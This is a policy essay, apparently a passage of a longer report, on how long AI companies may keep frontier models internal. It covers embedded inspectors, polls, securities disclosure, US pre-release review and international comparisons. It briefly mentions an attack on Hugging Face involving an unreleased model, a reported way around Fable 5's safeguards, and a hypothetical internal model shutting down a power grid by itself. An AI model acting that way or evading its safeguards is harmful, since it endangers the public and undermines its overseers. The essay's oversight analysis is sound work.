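A report that finds no sabotage means little if the inspectors saw only a small part of the company's work. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that the developer give inspectors whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason to them. OpenAI still decides what Transluce sees, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and found none, or was unable to look.

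Using the same inspectors at several companies would also help, because they could notice if one company refused to provide evidence that the others had supplied. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

Transluce has no power to stop anything itself. It can complain to executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the board does nothing, the inspectors need somewhere else to go. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that they eventually take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. A regulator could then use the inspectors' evidence to decide whether to halt the use of a model. That would be better than giving a private nonprofit a veto, but a powerful regulator can still act too slowly, as the agency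 behind Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did.

There are too few qualified inspectors. METR's small team spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, and METR has now agreed to work at OpenAI as well. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't question the model involved.

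Demand for evaluators will increase because Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Standard contracts would save time, and steady funding would let evaluators train more staff. But many people with the necessary skills already work for the companies that need inspecting, so the shortage of evaluators will probably last longer than disputes over access.

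### Which reasons for openness remain

Inspectors are best at checking a company's claims about a secret model. They can compare a public statement with internal records, test whether monitoring works and investigate an accident while the logs still exist. Unlike outside users, they can do this before release. They could also reassure a rival that overestimates the company's lead, provided the rival believes them.

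Inspectors, like other hired auditors, can't examine a system in as many different ways as the public can, though they may find a fault in the monitoring that no customer could detect. Outsiders also can't reproduce the inspectors' findings from a description of evidence they aren't allowed to see. If a company discovers a better safeguard during a closed period, its inspectors can recommend that it publish the method, but other developers can't use the safeguard until it does.

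The argument about concentrated power is harder to answer with disclosure to inspectors. Outside inspectors make a secret plot riskier to attempt and can warn other institutions, but they don't give anyone else a comparable model. If they report only to the board, they just add a few people to the small group that knows about the model.

An inspector such as METR can judge whether a danger is as small as Anthropic claims, but it has no authority to accept that danger on the public's behalf. Voters and legislators could make that decision only if an inspector's public report revealed that the model exists, roughly what it can do, how the company uses it and what the inspectors were not allowed to examine. Transluce's current agreement with OpenAI rules out publishing its results on such a model.

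## How politics decides whether long closed periods are tolerated

No American law limits how long a company may use a model internally without releasing it, so a closed period can last as long as officials, investors and voters tolerate it. That depends on what they know about the model and whether they fear its release more than its continued use inside the company.

### The political case for and against

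A politician has good reasons to prefer a closed model to a dangerous release. Suppose a company's new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and its safeguards sometimes fail. If officials let the company sell it, voters will blame them for the first attack. Few voters will complain if the company keeps back a product they have never tried. A closed model is also harder for foreign rivals to copy and easier to supervise, because a dozen inspectors can watch what one company does with its computers, but no agency can watch every customer. This argument is strongest when the main danger comes from customers and the inspectors can stop the company as well as observe it.

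The case against long closed periods is that people can't regulate models they don't know about. Legislators usually act after constituents complain, reporters investigate or somebody gets hurt. A secret model may cause none of this until it has helped build something more powerful. Toh wants safeguards to cover what companies do behind closed doors, but nobody has bought a secret model or lost a job to it, so few voters have a personal reason to support him. Officials who know about the model may prefer to keep it secret, especially if the company gives them early access.

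### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The best recent figures are from AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. The table also includes the Economist/YouGov result reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), and two older polls that Public Citizen (2026) collected.

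| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026; Americans | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Ipsos | March 2026; Americans | Whether AI development needs to slow down | 66% agree |
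| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025; US adults | Support for slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly three-quarters in favour |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | August 2023; voters | Trust in technology executives to regulate themselves | 82% don't trust them |

These figures do not show a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. People tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, so AP-NORC's three-answer question is a fairer test than an agree-or-disagree question. The Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen campaign for regulation, but their numbers are close to those of pollsters who don't. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

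None of the questions in the table is about a model that a company keeps to itself. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be glad that a company is holding a model back, or might object to the research it does in the meantime. A more useful question would be whether a company should have to tell the public when it has a model much stronger than the ones it sells.

The evidence on compulsory safety disclosure is similarly indirect. Public Citizen cites a finding that 77% of voters, including 75% of Republicans, want the government to do more to regulate AI. The 1,002 registered voters in a 2026 Fox News poll ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. Together with the distrust of executives, these results suggest that voters would not be satisfied with a company's own word about a secret model. The results don't show whether voters would want the facts published or would accept a confidential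 inspection.

Americans may not trust the government to inspect models confidentially either. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Telling officials about a model while keeping it from the public would require trust that most Americans don't have.

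The national security argument also appeals more to officials than to voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that, in the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half gave the same importance to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Confidence in an American lead does not explain this, since more Americans think China is ahead. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced in AI, 31% of men named China and 18% the United States. Among women, 41% named China and 7% the United States.

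Even an opinion this widespread can have little effect if people don't vote on it. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. He finds the lack of a partisan divide striking when Americans disagree along party lines about almost everything else.

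### Patel's forecast about jobs

Patel expects public anger to push companies towards secrecy. He thinks AI is probably a year or two from doing some white-collar jobs from start to finish. As far as the data show, it can't do this yet. Once it can, each new release might put another group of workers out of a job. Companies would worry that voters or the government would punish them for releasing stronger models, but wouldn't expect the same reaction to closed-door research. Public concern would then lead to longer closed periods instead of slower development.

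The first half of this forecast has good support. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and almost 75% of respondents in the Ipsos poll wanted the government to act to prevent such losses. If people are this worried before large losses have happened, a release that clearly eliminated many jobs would probably provoke a strong reaction.

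Patel's other assumption, that closed research avoids the reaction, is weaker. A company can hide a model but not its data centres. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, and 31% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major races before the midterm elections. This opposition is about electricity and land, which a company needs whether or not it sells its best model. Unreleased models have also made news themselves, most notably in the attack on Hugging Face.

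Holding a model back may postpone the anger and make it worse. Suppose a company improves its model three times in nine months. If it releases each version, accountants have a chance to adapt after the first and second. If it releases only the third, they face all three improvements at once. A company that cared about its reputation would therefore have a reason to release gradually, but one that expected to have superintelligence by the time people got angry might not care.

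Companies also try to influence which rules politicians adopt. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought the draft might be no better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, also complained that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks contains no binding rules on internal deployment, which is directly relevant to closed periods.

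Amodei replied that Anthropic needed flexibility in its frameworks and conceded that it could have handled the bill better. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53 when that was politically risky. Both men have a point. Anthropic has backed more regulation than its commercial interests would suggest, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier has a reason to keep flexibility in how it uses its models internally.

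### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic disclosed some of its plans for AI-driven AI research because it wanted to sell shares. A company that offers shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually a form called an S-1, describing its business and the main risks to investors. Investors can sue if the statement is misleading, which gives the company a stronger incentive to disclose dangers that could cost investors money than most AI laws provide.

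In October Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. CBS News counted 93 pages of risks in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He concluded that the company would not slow down alone, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. The next month Anthropic announced a short waiting period and training delay, which went somewhat further than he expected.

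Under California's law, a state office would have received a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. In its public S-1, Anthropic said that it intends to use its models to build better ones and considers this essential to its survival. This is a good argument for disclosure rules with real penalties.

But securities law is designed to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A danger to the public belongs in an S-1 only if it might hurt the company, for instance through lawsuits. A company can also describe a risk in general terms without naming the model that creates it. Companies that raise money privately, as Safe Superintelligence has done, don't file an S-1.

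The accounts also show how long Anthropic could afford to stay closed. By Mowshowitz's reading, it had $131 billion on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. To pay for this, it needs large revenues or new investment, so it has a strong reason to keep selling something. But it could satisfy many customers with older models and reserve the newest for research. Shareholders who objected would have limited power to stop it, since a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

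### How voluntary testing came to resemble licensing

The US government became closely involved after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared possible checks on AI models to the approval of new drugs. In May the administration pulled a draft order over fears of losing ground to China, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) recounts in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

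Trump signed a milder order on 2 June, which encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a voluntary framework under which the government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who may use a model early. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

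Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic under export control law to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

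Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would practically stop new releases. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Access returned on 1 July. The government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew something Anthropic didn't.

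While those models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI offered the model to about 20 government-approved companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

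Critics from different political camps called this licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" in Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, complained that the system was informal and lacked consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

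The description is fair for releases. No statute required OpenAI to ask permission, but it waited for permission anyway, without the published criteria and right of appeal that an ordinary licence would provide. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry even began to wish for the kind of regulation they had disliked under President Biden.

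Officials exercised nearly all of this control at release. OpenAI needed approval for its customers but not for its own researchers. As approval becomes slower and less certain, a company has more reason to skip release and use the model internally.

The directive to Anthropic was a partial exception because it covered the company's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so officials already have one way to restrict access within a laboratory. It is a crude tool because it sorts people by nationality. It would let an American use a model for the riskiest research while barring a foreign colleague from testing its safety.

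### A government that keeps its own rules secret

The administration finished the voluntary framework around 1 August and did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

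The government soon handed over 132 pages, but these revealed "very partly" what the framework was, in the words of Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it refused to release anything more, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal covered 30 records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes from the government's own index:

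- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a draft order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework
- 28 emails and letters that tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early

The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of legal advice and internal deliberation. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since details of the hacking tests could help a foreign government and companies don't want rivals to see their customer lists. It is much harder to justify hiding the legal basis for the framework or the general terms on which companies take part.

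The secrecy also weakens the argument that government inspectors can stand in for the public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. In his earlier article, he imagined the White House giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the present arrangements voters would have no way to find out.

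Such an arrangement can benefit both the company, which gets protection from rivals and critics, and officials, who can use its secret model for cyberdefence or intelligence. Officials who depend on the model have less reason to end the closed period and more reason to classify the company's work.

### The lawsuit over calls to slow down

Companies might avoid long secret periods by publicly agreeing to slow down together. American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

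The subscribers have a difficult case because American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements or conduct by rivals. Executives may also lawfully ask the government for regulation. But companies can change their behaviour to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

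Companies face less legal risk when they delay a release alone. A developer that quietly keeps a model internal for six months has made no agreement with anyone. If it discussed the delay with competitors, or even announced it in terms that invited them to follow, it might have to defend its conduct in court. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would largely remove this risk, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than coordinating with each other.

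### The United States, Europe and China

Political conditions differ enough that the same closed period might attract a lawsuit in one place and no attention in another.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's main control over new models | Export orders and informal requests, mostly at release | The AI Act, mostly when a model goes on the market | Rules for public services, and the Communist Party's influence over companies |
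| Control over internal use | Confidential reports to states; export orders can exclude foreign staff | Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies | The 2023 rules exempt it, but officials can demand information |
| Who can challenge secrecy | Courts, Congress, the press and voters | Courts, the European Parliament, the press and voters | Very few people outside the Party |
| Main reason to tolerate secrecy | Staying ahead of China | Little, since most leading developers are elsewhere | Catching up with the United States |

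The European Union has the least to gain from secrecy and the least power to limit it. American companies develop most of the models it wants to know about, and they can keep the best ones off its market. In June, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision made in Washington without their governments' involvement. If the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, European officials may find it harder to test such models before release.

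China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so on paper a long closed period is even easier there. But a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, and a company would struggle to refuse if the Party asked what it had built. The state could know a great deal about a secret model while the public knew nothing, and no independent newspaper, court or election could correct that.

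So far the leading Chinese companies have been less secretive about their models than American ones, because they release so many weights. The American framework does not cover such releases. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If Chinese companies catch up with the frontier, they may have less to gain from releasing their best models.

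### What would change the limits

The table separates what has already happened from what might follow. The forecasts are inferences from a single eventful year.

| Change | Evidence so far | Forecast for closed periods |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster involving a released model | One suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards was enough for officials to take it offline | Longer, because release would look more dangerous |
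| A disaster caused by a secret model | After the attack on Hugging Face, companies invited evaluators in, but Congress did not restrict internal use | Shorter or more closely supervised, if the public learns the cause |
| Large job losses | Most Americans expect them, but AI has yet to automate whole white-collar jobs | Longer at first; shorter if voters also blame internal research |
| A change of government | AI concern crosses party lines, and neither party has a clear advantage | Uncertain; more public scrutiny is likelier than a strict limit |
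| A breakthrough by a rival | Fear of China helped to stop the draft order in May | Longer and more secret, with less support for waiting periods |

The forecast about incidents depends on whom the public blames. If a criminal used a public model to shut down a power grid, the case for keeping models internal would be stronger, but if an internal model shut down the grid by itself, that would show that keeping it internal had not worked. The company would have an interest in describing the internal model's action as a technical mistake, so investigators with access to its records could affect the political outcome as much as the incident itself.

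Job losses are the most predictable of these changes and may have the least helpful effect. Legislators can easily see a released product and tax it, delay it or ban it from certain jobs. If they respond only to what they can see, they will make release more burdensome without restricting the research, as Patel expects. They could avoid this by applying the same conditions to internal use.

A rival's breakthrough would probably do the most to extend secrecy. Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and he would have a stronger argument if China were visibly ahead. The polls suggest that voters care more about human control than about this competition, but none were taken just after a rival announced a breakthrough.

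The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections is the first chance to see whether public concern changes anything. Trump can veto new laws until January 2029, and Congress seldom has the two-thirds majority it needs to override him. But a party that controls even one chamber can hold hearings and demand documents without his signature. Conner proposed that the next Congress investigate the June restrictions if the last one would not. It could start by requesting the seven-page framework.
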